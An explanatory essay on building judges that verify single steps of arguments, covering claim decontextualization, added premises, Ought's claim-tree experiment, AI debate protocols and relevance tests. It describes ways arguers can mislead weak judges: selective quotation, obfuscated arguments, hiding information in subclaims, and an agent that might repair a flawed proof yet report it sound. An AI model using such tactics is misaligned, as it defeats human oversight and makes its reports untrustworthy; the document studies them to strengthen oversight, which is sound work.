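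- a reader can interpret s′ with no context at all;
- s′ on its own is true in the same circumstances as s in c.

This means replacing pronouns, completing names and adding phrases such as "at the 2018 Cannes Film Festival". In the well argument, "the sample was within the limit" might become "the sample, with 12 mg/L of nitrate measured as nitrogen, was within the limit of 50 mg/L measured as the whole ion". A judge who reads this version has a good chance of spotting the mistake.

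Choi and colleagues had annotators do this for thousands of sentences from Wikipedia. About 30% of the sentences needed no change, about 60% could stand alone after small edits, and the annotators gave up on roughly 10%. Sentences from arguments are probably harder to edit this way. Choi and colleagues chose Wikipedia because a pilot study found news and literary texts much more difficult, and they selected sentences so that most would be easy to edit. Within Wikipedia, medical and mathematical articles were harder than articles on popular history and culture, because readers need background knowledge or the preceding paragraphs to understand them.

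Some of the rules would have to change for a step judge. The rules let annotators delete words like "therefore", which make no sense without the text before them. In a step, "therefore" marks an inference, so the designer should keep it and supply the premises it refers to.

The definition also leaves out anything that a sentence only implies. Suppose someone asks whether Croatia has ever won the football World Cup, and the reply is that its best result was losing the 2018 final. The reply implies "no", but the rewritten sentence only has to preserve the statement about the best result. This restriction suits a step judge. Readers of the well argument may take "a wet month may read higher" to mean "higher than the limit", but the arguer hasn't said so, and adding it would give the judge a stronger claim than the arguer made.

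In *Molecular Facts*, Gunjal and Durrett (2024) study how much context to add to a language model's factual claims when checking them. One of their examples is a claim that Ann Jansson won a medal at the European Athletics Championships. More than one person has that name, so a checker can find support for the claim in an article about the wrong one. "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" removes the ambiguity. Adding her date of birth and her club makes the claim harder to confirm, since many articles about her won't mention them.

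Gunjal and Durrett turn this into a rule. Among the rewrites that make the claim's meaning unambiguous, the best is the one that the most documents fully support. A step judge has premises rather than documents, but extra detail causes a similar problem, because the premises have to support every detail the rewrite adds. To check that the sample was within the limit, the judge needs the unit but not the weather on the day.

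Gunjal and Durrett measured the harm from adding too much context, using 812 claims from ChatGPT's answers. A model rewrote each claim, and another model wrote an article that supported everything except one added detail. For example, "the album was released in 2018" became a sentence about a *compilation* album, and the article did not say that the album was a compilation. The checker then rejected the claim, although the article confirmed the date. After reviewing such cases by hand, they estimated that 1.7% of rewrites had this problem with a cautious prompt and 9.6% with a simpler one. At those rates, an argument with 50 steps would contain about one such rewrite with the cautious prompt and about five with the simpler one.

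Adding too little did more damage in Gunjal and Durrett's other experiment, which used 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name. The table compares the bare claims with three kinds of rewrite. "Two-stage" is their own method, in which a model first decides what makes the name ambiguous and then adds a detail to resolve it. The last three columns show the results of checking 25 claims by hand for each kind of rewrite.

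| Form of the claim | Average words | Correct verdicts, all claims | Correct verdicts, unsupported claims | Right amount added | Too much added | Still ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare claim | 7.6 | 68.7% | 22.4% | – | – | – |
| Cautious prompt | 9.9 | 73.4% | 31.9% | 24% | 0% | 76% |
| Simple prompt | 15.6 | 76.2% | 33.6% | 16% | 56% | 28% |
| Two-stage | 15.0 | 74.7% | 38.8% | 52% | 24% | 24% |

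When given bare claims, the checker accepted more than three quarters of those it should have rejected, often because an article about a namesake seemed to confirm them. Every kind of rewrite reduced these false acceptances, but even the best left about 61%. The simple prompt had the highest overall accuracy although it often added too much context, so in this setting ambiguity seems to have been a more serious problem than excess context. The checker was a small model, and a current one would probably do better with all four forms. In the check by hand, even the most careful method added the right amount only about half the time, which is a reason for caution about automating the rewriting.

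*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) separates the core of a claim from its qualifiers to try to keep an error in the added detail from invalidating the whole claim. From the sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments", it extracts a core claim about the population and attaches the date and the exclusion as separate labels. The judge sees all the parts but can mark a single one as wrong, so if only the date is mistaken, the core claim still counts as supported. In the well argument, "measured as nitrogen" could be such a label.

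They compared this format with ordinary rewritten sentences from an earlier system, VeriScore, on long answers by GPT-4. Qwen3.5 judged 98.5% of the claims with separate qualifiers faithful to the source, against 97.0% of the rewritten sentences. But it judged only 95.4% of the claims with qualifiers able to stand alone, against 98.0% of the rewritten sentences. A look through the output suggested that VeriScore sometimes adds information that the source doesn't contain. The differences are small and the judges were models, but a second judge model found the same pattern.

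Liu and colleagues also found that dividing short claims is mostly not worth it when the evidence is already at hand. On a collection of difficult fact-checking problems, Qwen3.5 scored 86.2 when it judged each claim undivided and 85.9 when it used their method. The gap was wider for a smaller version of the model, which scored 87.6 and 83.5 respectively. Their method tends to be too strict, because one rejected part is enough to reject the claim. A designer who has already cut an argument into steps should therefore be wary of cutting the steps up further.

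Adding context to a claim can make it unclear which part the judge should verify. Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024) raise this problem in *DnDScore* and have the judge verify the claim alongside the contextual information. The same arrangement would suit a step judge, which could see the step in the arguer's own words with a note beneath it, such as "the laboratory's figure is for nitrogen". The note helps the judge interpret the step, and the judge can still check the note against the arguer's words. Sun's instructions similarly require the agent to copy every mathematical sentence of the proof word for word before explaining it. All the judges could get the same short list of definitions and units for terms that recur throughout an argument, provided that no definition reveals the conclusion.

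Whoever writes the notes can still add too little or too much, so it makes sense to test for both. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) includes a checklist for this. A model checks whether each rewritten claim has enough qualifiers and explicit references, and whether it adds anything missing from the question, the context and the original sentence. The unit in the well argument would pass if it came from the laboratory's report, but not if the note's writer had guessed it.

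### Missing premises and the risk of charity

Some gaps need another premise rather than a clearer word. *VeriCoT* uses a model to generate one whenever a step neither follows from nor contradicts what the system has accepted. In one example, a child named Charlie was born in 2005, and one step is that he is at most 18 in 2023. This doesn't formally follow from his birth year without a premise connecting birth years with ages, so the model generates the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year. A logic solver can then derive the claim, since 2023 − 2005 = 18.

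A judge model can then assess the premises that pass the system's consistency check. If a premise comes from a document, the judge checks whether the document supports it. If it comes from common sense, the judge receives the context and the step and assesses whether the premise is acceptable.

Almost no reasoning passes without this help. The table shows how much of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's reasoning passed, and how often its final answers were right, on three sets of problems.

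| Problems | Passed, no added premises | Passed, with added premises | Right answers among those passed | Right answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (small sets of facts and rules) | 3.3% | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 2.9% | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
| SARA (tax law) | 0.6% | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

Reasoning that passed with added premises led to right answers more often than reasoning in general, though the difference was only about 3 points on the biomedical questions. This is indirect evidence that the added premises were mostly harmless, since a right answer doesn't show that the steps were sound. The judge model rated 84% to 93% of the common-sense premises acceptable across the sets, and 77% to 81% of them necessary. Acceptability was lowest in tax law, where a plausible assumption can easily be wrong.

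The problem with adding premises is that it can make any step valid. If the step goes from P to a, adding "if P, then a" is always enough. Testing for consistency rules out very little, as a variation on the Charlie example shows. According to *VeriCoT*, the system would report a contradiction if the step had said that Charlie is at most 15. But someone who is at most 15 is also at most 18, so the claim is unsupported rather than contradictory. By its own rules, the system would then look for another premise to support the claim, and the result would depend on whether the judge model rejects that premise.

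A helpful reader does much the same when filling in what an arguer must have meant. Informal logicians call this charity, and it is often the right way to read. The kernel proofs need the premise that the diagonal entries are positive, which experts would grant at once. The step about the well needs the premise that the laboratory's figure and the limit use the same unit. That premise is just as natural and fits everything the judge can see, but it is false if the laboratory reported nitrogen. The judge cannot tell from the wording of the two steps which premise is safe. It would have to know the field to judge the premise about the kernels, and someone has to check the laboratory's report to settle the one about the well.

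Sun's instructions are meant to limit how charitably the agent judges a step. The agent may not verify a step by substituting a different proof, or accept papers it happens to find online merely to make a proof work. For each outside statement it uses, it must record the exact version, a proof or source, and why the statement applies. The last item matters because even a true theorem doesn't apply to a step that doesn't meet its conditions.

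Explaining a step is hard to distinguish from repairing it. In the run that accepted the proof about the Lie group, the agent closed one gap with its own four-part argument instead of citing an existing theorem. Experts had already accepted that proof, so this did no harm. An agent that did the same for a flawed proof might repair it and then report that the original was sound.

A judge can give a conditional verdict instead of repairing or rejecting the step. Sun's agent can do a version of this by recording that a step is complete except for an outside statement it has not yet confirmed. For the well, the verdict would be "this follows if the laboratory measured the whole ion". Someone with access to the report can check that in a minute without knowing the rest of the argument. However, somebody has to check every condition, and a cautious judge may produce many. If the figures from *VeriCoT*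 are a guide, around a fifth of the common-sense conditions will be unnecessary.

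## Who selects the context, and what can be left out

Somebody has to pick the premises, definitions and passages that a step judge sees. In the well argument, the words "results as N" at the top of the laboratory's report change the verdict on the first step. An arguer who wants the step to pass has a reason to leave those words out, while an opponent who has read the report has a reason to quote them. A separate extractor, a person or model whose only job is to find the context, has no reason to hide the words but gains nothing by finding them.

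Research on AI debate gives some idea of what happens when one side selects all the evidence. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), human judges answered questions about science fiction stories that they couldn't read. Some judges followed a debate between two sides, and others worked with a single consultant who argued for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that many of the errors with a consultant arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Consultants in such experiments usually have to defend the wrong answer half the time, so this finding is mostly evidence about arguers who are trying to mislead.

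A common safeguard is to check quotations automatically. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), a program marks every quotation that matches the hidden text exactly, and the judge is told to trust only those. This stops an arguer from inventing evidence, but not from quoting real words that mean something else in context, which was a serious problem in an experiment Ought published in January 2020.

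### Ought's experiment with film reviews

Ought used reviews by the critic Roger Ebert and human participants in every role:

1. An expert reads a whole review and writes a claim about it, which serves as the conclusion of the argument. The expert has to be at least 90% sure that the claim is true, or at least 90% sure that it is false.
2. The expert supports the conclusion with subclaims, and supports each subclaim with quotations from the review.
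3. A second expert, who has also read the review, attacks each step. This opponent can only quote from the review and cannot comment on the quotations.
4. Judges who have not read the review see one step each and say how likely its claim is. For a subclaim, they go by the quotations on both sides. For the conclusion, they assume that all the subclaims are true.

Each side could quote about 200 characters per step, or roughly 35 words. A review could run to 5,000 characters, so the judge of a subclaim saw less than a tenth of it. That judge did not see the conclusion, though the judge of the top step had to.

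Ought called these arguments claim trees and analysed 49 of them, 24 with true conclusions and 25 with false ones. The full version of a tree, at "depth 2", had a top step and about three subclaims. The 49 trees had 207 steps in total, and an average of seven or eight people judged each step. Ought also tried a depth-1 version, in which quotations support the conclusion directly, and a depth-0 version with the conclusion alone. At depth 0 the judges were guessing, with a median estimate of 50% for both true and false conclusions.

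The judges of a step often disagreed, so Ought took a chosen percentile of their estimates and called the step valid if the result was above a chosen threshold. With estimates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, for example, the 25th percentile is 17.5%. A tree passed only if all its steps were valid.

In the table, precision is the share of accepted conclusions that were true, and recall is the share of true conclusions that the judges accepted.

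| Version | Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 0, best setting | 72nd | 59% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Depth 1, best setting | 30th | 69% | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Depth 2, best setting | 1st | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Depth 2 | 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Depth 2 | 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Depth 2 | 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

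Ought found that few settings did well, and it chose the best ones after seeing the data, looking for the highest recall with a precision above 0.80. At depth 2, the chosen setting accepted 11 conclusions, 10 of them true, and rejected 14 true ones. It practically let the most sceptical judge decide each step. When the median judge decided, with a threshold of 75%, accuracy fell to 0.55, compared with 0.51 for rejecting every tree.

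The judges detected some signs of error. Going by the 25th percentile, nine of the trees with false conclusions had a step that scored below 25%, compared with one of the trees with true conclusions. But judges tended to believe what they read, and the average estimate was above 50% for most steps, including those with false claims.

Ought gives several other reasons for caution. The same expert wrote the conclusion and the argument for it, and was instructed to choose claims that suited trees of depth 2. These experts worked for Ought and knew the experiment's purpose. Some participants had judged more than one step of a tree. The judge of a top step at depth 2 also had more context, with up to 400 characters of subclaims and 200 of opposing quotations, while a judge at depth 1 saw 200 of each, though some of the extra characters were standard phrases with no information. Even with this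 advantage, the results for depth 2 weren't clearly different from those for depth 1, so they don't show that dividing an argument into more steps helps.

Ought planned further experiments. Wei Dai wrote in a comment on *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Owain_Evans, 2020) that the results did not seem very conclusive and that he could not find anything more recent.

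### Quotations that the rest of the text cancels

Ought then went through the errors one by one, using the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. It counted nine false acceptances and twelve false rejections. (The precision of 0.60 at this setting implies eight false acceptances, so one of the figures must be slightly off.)

In many trees, a short quotation q made a false claim S look likely, although the full text t made it very unlikely:

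P(S | q) > 0.6

P(S | q, t) < 0.1

One such claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations were "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". A judge who sees only these will reasonably think of teenagers. The reviewer was describing immature people in their twenties, which is clear from other remarks in the review, such as one that a member of the group is a college graduate, but the opponent couldn't fit enough of these remarks into 200 characters. Ought says that a slightly longer quotation, of perhaps 300 characters, would have been enough in some trees, while in others the relevant context was spread over the whole review.

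The two inequalities also suggest a test for what a designer can leave out. If the full text would hardly change the probability of the step's claim, so that P(S | q, t) is close to P(S | q), the judge doesn't need the rest of the text. But only someone who has read t can apply this test, so a judge who sees only q has to trust that person's honesty and care.

How easily an opponent can correct a misleading quotation depends on the kind of text. For the laboratory report, the opponent only needs to quote the heading "results as N", because that convention applies to every figure in the report. In a film review, the meaning of "kids" depends on tone and on details several paragraphs away. Ought found that irony and figurative language caused some of the difficulty, because the literal reading was more plausible without context.

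A limit on quotation also hurts honest arguers. In six of the twelve false rejections, the evidence for a true conclusion was ambiguous or too indirect to fit into a small tree. A paragraph in one review describes the indignities a decent woman called Ruth puts up with, such as a racist at the nursing home where she works and a stranger who spoils the plot of her book. Ought reads it as praise for the film, but no single sentence in it is explicit praise. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees also contributed to eight of the twelve rejections.

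### Evidence that is absent

In eight of the nine false acceptances, the judges failed to notice that nothing supported some part of the claim. Ought's example is a claim that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement reach the world although China had banned the film. The subclaims were roughly these:

- The reviewer emphasises the film's political statements about Chinese history.
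- The reviewer emphasises its criticism of Chinese Communism.
- The reviewer describes its politically charged reception.
- The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

None of these includes what the reviewer was excited about, which was the film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics. The judges overlooked the omission. The opponent couldn't point it out, because a quotation can't easily show that something is missing from a text, and the reviewer never wrote "I am not talking about the politics".

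In the case of the banned film, the judge could have found the gap in the step itself, since the claim doesn't follow from the subclaims, so more text might not have helped. The judges in the activists case lacked information, and couldn't have worked out the characters' ages however careful they were. Ought lists better instructions and training among the possible remedies, along with simpler steps, since complicated steps also contributed to eight of the nine false acceptances. Three of the nine conclusions may not have been clearly false.

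The well argument could fail in the same way. If the laboratory's report never mentioned the unit, an opponent who can only quote would have nothing to quote. Somebody would have to tell the judge that the report doesn't state whether the figure is for nitrate or nitrogen.

### Letting the opponent argue

Ought suggested letting opponents make claims in their own words, backed by quotations and open to challenge, but had not tried this. An opponent could then argue that the activists are adults, since the reviewer calls one a graduate, or that the four subclaims leave out why the reviewer was glad.

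When the opponent says that something is missing from a text the judge hasn't read, the judge can't confirm it. But if the statement is false, the arguer can usually refute it by quoting the passage, so it makes sense to give the arguer one reply. If the arguer doesn't quote the passage, that is some evidence that the opponent is right.

Debates about hidden texts resemble this arrangement, though the judges see much more than Ought's did. Transcripts in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* can run to 900 words, while the judge of one of Ought's subclaims saw roughly 70 words of quotation. Any improvement could therefore come from the extra text as well as from the freedom to argue. In the earlier studies summarized by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debate did better than a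 single consultant when the debaters could read a source text that the judge could not, but the first experiments, with short debates and no full access to the information, did not make judges more accurate.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that when nothing is hidden from a weak AI judge, debate does not significantly outperform asking that judge directly. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, suggest that when texts are hidden from the judge, some of the gains come from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking. This is a fair criticism of debate as a way to improve reasoning, but it is fairly good news for a step judge, because the opponent's job is to retrieve the missing passage.

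Elasky and colleagues' own experiments concern the other kind of failure, where the judge has all the information but overlooks a flaw. Their judges saw a programming task or a visual puzzle together with a stronger model's answer. A critic as strong as the answering model then wrote, in its own words, whether the answer was right. This raised the average of the judges' scores on right and wrong answers by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models, compared with showing judges only the answering model's defence of its answer. The judges' false acceptances fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while false rejections stayed about the same. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument brought no measurable improvement.

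The other two pairs showed no effect. In those pairs, the critic was hardly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge also did less checking of its own after a critic gave its view, which the judge treated as testimony to summarise. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Still, a designer who lets opponents argue should probably tell the judge to check their claims.

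Human judges may also benefit. Carro and colleagues had people choose between two statements on unfamiliar scientific topics, then showed them a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of at most 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change. The two groups started from different levels, and 57.6% is not far above guessing. Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the drop could be chance.

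### Judges who ask for more, and extractors with no stake

A judge could also ask for more text. Asking how old the activists were would have helped, but a judge who finds "kids" clear has no reason to ask. Likewise, a judge who doesn't know about the two units for nitrate sees nothing wrong with "12 is less than 50". Elasky and colleagues let judges question the debaters in preliminary runs with one model and found no significant effect on accuracy, which they report agrees with earlier work. However, those judges could already see the whole problem, and they were questioning an interested party. It might well be more useful to ask a neutral search tool for every passage that mentions the characters' ages.

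An extractor with no stake could do that search without waiting for the judge to become suspicious. It would receive the step's claim and the whole text, and look for anything that makes the claim more or less likely. It wouldn't need the conclusion, whereas the arguer and the opponent both know it and may select passages that give it away. The extractor could also report finding nothing, for example that no passage shows what the reviewer was glad about.

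The models that listed premises for Mukherjee and colleagues were extractors of this sort, and they found most of the premises. Their task was easier, however, because they only had to find the statements that a step relies on. To find a passage that undermines a step, an extractor has to understand how the passage affects the claim, and an extractor that can do this could probably judge the step itself. If so, the judge adds less than it seems to, and errors by the extractor become the main risk. An opponent at least has an incentive to keep looking. The two approaches could be combined by letting the extractor choose first and then letting both sides add what they think it missed. Neither Ought nor the debate experiments tested this.

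### Debates that end in one small claim

In some debate protocols, a human judges only one small claim at the end of a long exchange, and the rules determine who picks it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large software change. A critic says that one function returns the wrong value, and the two sides narrow the dispute to a single library call. They then disagree only about which version of the library is in use, which a person can check without understanding the rest of the code.

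Usually the opponent picks the claim. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) analyses a protocol in which the opponent can let each of the arguer's claims pass or stop at one of them, and the verifier then rules on that claim alone. This works if the opponent can find the flaw. Suppose the arguer falsely says that a very large number is prime, and divides the proof into claims that each rule out factors in one range. A quick test can show both sides that the number isn't prime, so one of the claims must be false. But finding the false one means factoring the number, which may be practically impossible. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

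In prover-estimator debate (Brown-Cohen et al.), the arguer picks instead. The arguer (the "prover") divides its claim into subclaims, and the opponent (the "estimator") only has to estimate how likely each one is to be true. The arguer then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim, and a human judgement in the last round decides the outcome.

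The arguer can be allowed to choose the subclaim because it scores points only where the estimates are wrong. If one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which, the estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true, and the arguer can't expect to gain much whichever one it picks.

The drawback is that some sound arguments fail, because the protocol works for honest arguers only if their arguments are stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε, when each subclaim's answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the answer to the main claim has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing. If the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do, ρ is about 4. If an argument needs all 50 of its steps, ρ is 50. Most mathematical proofs also need every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could leave mathematical subclaims to Lean and keep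 debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, replace the arguer's choice with a lottery. The arguer divides its claim into subclaims and gives an answer to each. Call a set of subclaims critical if reversing the answers in it would reverse the answer to the main claim. The opponent then does the following:

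1. It gives each subclaim i a weight tᵢ ≥ 0, so that the weights in every critical set add up to at least 1 and the total of all the weights is as small as possible. This total is ρ.
2. If ρ is above an agreed limit, the argument is too sensitive and the arguer loses at once.
3. Otherwise, the opponent draws one subclaim at random, with probability tᵢ/ρ, and the debate continues with that subclaim.

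If the arguer's main claim is wrong, correcting its wrong answers would reverse the main claim, so the wrong answers form a critical set. The draw therefore selects one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. After d rounds, the human sees a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, unless the arguer has already lost.

Suppose the arguer says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, and that a majority is enough. If there is no majority, at least 17 of the 66 don't support the claim, and a random draw from the 66 finds one of these about a quarter of the time. Over two such rounds, the chance of finding the error is about 1 in 16, so the opponent would need around 47 runs to catch it with 95% probability. If the arguer says that only 50 of the 99 support the claim, a single wrong paper overturns the majority. The chance over two rounds could then be as low as 1 in 2,500, which would require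 about 7,500 runs for the same probability. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers.

An opponent in this protocol doesn't need to know where the flaw is, and can influence what the judge sees only by calculating the weights. That removes much of the problem of biased selection. But the lottery selects only the claim, and both protocols make strong assumptions about the context around it.

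They treat human judgement as an oracle, which gives a fixed answer to every question and is right by definition. A final claim must therefore contain everything needed to judge it. If the last claim in a debate were that the activists are in high school, backed by the two quotations, and the human found this likely, the protocol would score it as true. The guarantees would still hold, but only about what people conclude from the quotations.

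Both protocols also assume that right answers to the subclaims lead to the right answer to the main claim. Li and colleagues require that people can easily verify this, and an arguer whose subclaims don't meet the requirement loses immediately. In Ought's experiment, the judges who read about the film banned in China had to verify this for only four subclaims, and they missed the gap. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that systematic human errors are still a problem, and that debaters might hide information in the subclaims.

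Neither paper reports experiments. Guan and Hou (2026) describe *When Debate Fails* as the first end-to-end test of prover-estimator debate. They trained small Llama models to debate questions about long passages, with a stronger model in place of the human at the end. The training didn't work. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the arguer's reward remained mostly negative. Most runs used a 1-billion-parameter model and the debates were shallow, so the results are weak evidence about what current models could do.

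However, the subclaims in the transcripts drifted away from the claims they were supposed to support, a problem that larger models might share. Nothing in the training penalised this directly. A judge who sees only the last subclaim can't notice the drift, and may give a correct verdict on something irrelevant to the argument. Guan and Hou propose restricting subclaims to a few fixed types, such as quoting evidence or pointing out a contradiction, each with fields that the arguer has to fill in.

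## Judging whether a step is relevant without knowing the conclusion

The drift in Guan and Hou's debates is hard to notice for a judge who doesn't know what the last subclaim was meant to support. A step judge who doesn't see the conclusion seems to be in the same position. The argument that such a judge cannot assess relevance is short:

1. Relevance is a relation. A step is relevant *to* something, just as a town is north of something.
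2. To judge whether a relation holds, one has to know both of the things it connects.
3. The thing a step has to be relevant to is the argument's conclusion.
4. So a judge who doesn't know the conclusion cannot judge whether a step is relevant.

The first two premises are hard to deny. The third is weak because a step can also be relevant to the question, which a judge can know without knowing the answer.

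### Relevance to a disputed fact

Courts have to decide whether evidence is relevant before there is a verdict, so their definition can't depend on one. Under Rule 401 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, printed in the U.S. Code's *Rules of Evidence* (2011), evidence is relevant if it meets two conditions:

- It has "any tendency" to make some fact more or less probable than the fact would be without it.
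- That fact is "of consequence in determining the action", which means the case before the court.

The words "more or less" make the rule neutral between the two sides. A committee comment on Minnesota's version of the rule, on the Minnesota Legislature's website, says that evidence needs only a slight tendency to prove or disprove a fact of consequence. The comment in Tennessee Courts' *Rule 401* calls the test lenient. It ties materiality to the words "of consequence", so evidence about an issue that doesn't matter to the case is not relevant, even if it is strong proof on that issue.

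The same test works for the well. Let H be the fact that nitrate in the well exceeds the limit in wet months, and suppose a judge gives H a probability of 0.30. The evidence E is a report that nitrate in this well rises after rain. The judge thinks such a report has a probability of 0.6 if the well exceeds the limit in wet months, and 0.2 if it doesn't. Then

P(H | E) = (0.6 × 0.30) / (0.6 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.70) = 0.18 / 0.32 ≈ 0.56

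The report raises the probability that the well exceeds the limit from 0.30 to 0.56, so it is relevant to that question. The calculation is the same whether the argument recommends approving the well, rejecting it or waiting, although someone arguing for approval has to explain the report away and someone arguing for delay will cite it. The claim that the dry-weather sample was within the limit is probably relevant too, because it makes a breach somewhat less likely.

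The judge therefore needs more than the wording of the question, though it doesn't need the answer. "Should the authority approve the well?" doesn't mention wet months. The judge has to work out that a breach in any season matters, and know enough about wells to expect the report more often in one case than in the other. A judge with no idea how rain affects wells might put both figures at 0.4. The probability would then stay at 0.30, and the report would look irrelevant. A designer could help by listing facts of consequence next to the question, such as whether the water exceeds the limit in any month and whether the households have another supply. Such a list can stay neutral between the possible answers.

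A step's relevance may also depend on a fact that the judge hasn't seen yet. If the laboratory had taken its sample in a wet month, the reading of 12 mg/L would already include any rise after rain, and the report would hardly make a breach more likely. Under Rule 104(b) in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Evidence*, whoever offers evidence whose relevance depends on another fact must also supply enough proof to support a finding that the fact exists. The court may admit the evidence on condition that this proof comes later.

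A step judge could give a conditional verdict in the same way, such as "relevant if the sample dates from dry weather". Conditional verdicts would be useful in long proofs, where the purpose of a lemma (an auxiliary result) on page 10 may not be clear until page 90.

A court doesn't know the verdict in advance, but it usually knows what each side is trying to prove, and it can ask a lawyer what a piece of evidence is for. Rule 401 is therefore a good reason to think that relevance can be defined without reference to the outcome, but much weaker evidence that people can apply the definition well without being told what the arguer is trying to prove.

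### When the question contains the conclusion

If the question is "prove that T", a judge who sees the question also sees the conclusion, T. Much of mathematics has this form. Other questions presuppose part of their answer, such as "why did the well fail its test?"

The simplest fix is to write "prove or disprove T". This hides which side the argument takes without changing which steps are relevant to T, since considerations for and against T both count. But the judge still knows that the conclusion is either T or its opposite, and the wording of T may suggest which. For example, "Prove or disprove that the constant is 7/3" strongly suggests that the constant is 7/3, because such a specific value is unlikely to have been chosen at random. "Find the constant" is better because it doesn't name a value. A designer would have to test how often judges guess the answer from the question.

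Proofs also make the probability test harder to apply. The report about the well changes the probability because it gives the judge new information. A valid step in a proof follows from what the judge already has, so for a perfect reasoner it wouldn't change the probability of T, and every step would count as irrelevant. A step can still help a real, imperfect judge by making T easier to prove, but the judge usually needs some idea of the plan to see that. In the proof that √2 is irrational, someone who knows the question but not the proof may see the step from "a² is even" to "a is even" as an unrelated fact about whole numbers.

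Showing the judge the next subgoal would help. The proof that √2 is irrational writes √2 as a fraction a/b in lowest terms, and the subgoal is to show that a and b are both even. The judge can see that "a is even" is half of this subgoal without knowing what the subgoal is for. Another judge then has to decide whether the subgoal is relevant to the goal above it, and so on up to a judge who sees the conclusion. Ought's claim trees worked this way.

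A chain of such verdicts can fail even if each verdict is right, because one claim can make a second more likely, and the second a third, without the first making the third more likely. On a fair die, learning that the result is more than three raises the probability of an even number from 1/2 to 2/3. Learning that the result is even raises the probability of a two from 1/6 to 1/3. But a result of more than three rules out a two. This problem affects arguments from evidence but not strict proofs, because a chain of valid steps is itself valid. The arguer usually writes the subgoals as well, so a dishonest arguer could choose a subgoal that makes an irrelevant step look useful.

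### Which steps the last step depends on

A program can also trace which steps are relevant to the conclusion, so that no judge has to see the conclusion. The program needs a list of the premises each step uses, which models can extract fairly well. It starts at the last step and works backwards, and every step it reaches is relevant because the conclusion depends on it. In the well argument, it would reach both "the sample was within the limit" and "a wet month may read higher". If the arguer had added that 12 and 50 make 62, the program would mark that step as irrelevant because no later step would use the sum.

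This catches steps that nothing uses, but a step can be unnecessary even if a later step uses it. Suppose the arguer first infers that 12 is less than a quarter of 50, and then infers from this that the sample was within the limit. The second step's premises may be minimal, since without "less than a quarter" the judge of that step would have no basis for judging it. But the arguer could have compared 12 with 50 directly. So an argument can contain an unnecessary step even when every step's premises are minimal.

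One could instead delete a step and check whether the conclusion still follows by some route. This would catch the detour, but it fails when two steps independently support the same claim. If two laboratories each found the water safe in dry weather, the argument still holds when either report is deleted, so testing one step at a time would mark both as unnecessary, even though deleting both would leave a gap.

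Tracing also misses evidence that the arguer mentions and then ignores. For example, an argument for approving the well might note the rise after rain in its second paragraph and never return to it. No later step depends on the rise, so the program marks it as irrelevant to the conclusion, but a judge who has only the question would say it matters a great deal. It makes sense to run both methods, because this kind of disagreement can reveal an objection that the arguer hasn't answered.

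Two recent studies of AI reasoning carry out a version of the deletion test. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured how much each sentence in a model's reasoning affects its final answer. For a sentence S, the method is:

1. Stop the reasoning just before S and let the model continue from there 100 times.
2. Keep the continuations that begin with a sentence of clearly different meaning from S.
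3. Let the model continue 100 times with S in place.
4. Compare the two distributions of final answers.

The importance of S is

D<sub>KL</sub>[ p(answer | S replaced) ‖ p(answer | S kept) ]

where D<sub>KL</sub>, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart.

They applied this to 20 pieces of reasoning by a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, one right and one wrong for each of ten hard mathematics problems. Sentences that set out a plan, or that expressed doubt and went back over earlier work, affected the answer more than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations.

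The ranking changed when Bogdan and colleagues measured importance by interrupting the model after each sentence and making it answer at once. By this measure, calculations moved the answers most. They explain that a calculation may be necessary for the answer and yet predetermined by the sentences before it. Replacing such a calculation changes little, because the model does it anyway a few lines later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) had the same problem with other kinds of sentence in *Thought Branches*, since the content of a sentence they had removed often reappeared later. They therefore also measured importance using only the continuations in which the content never reappeared.

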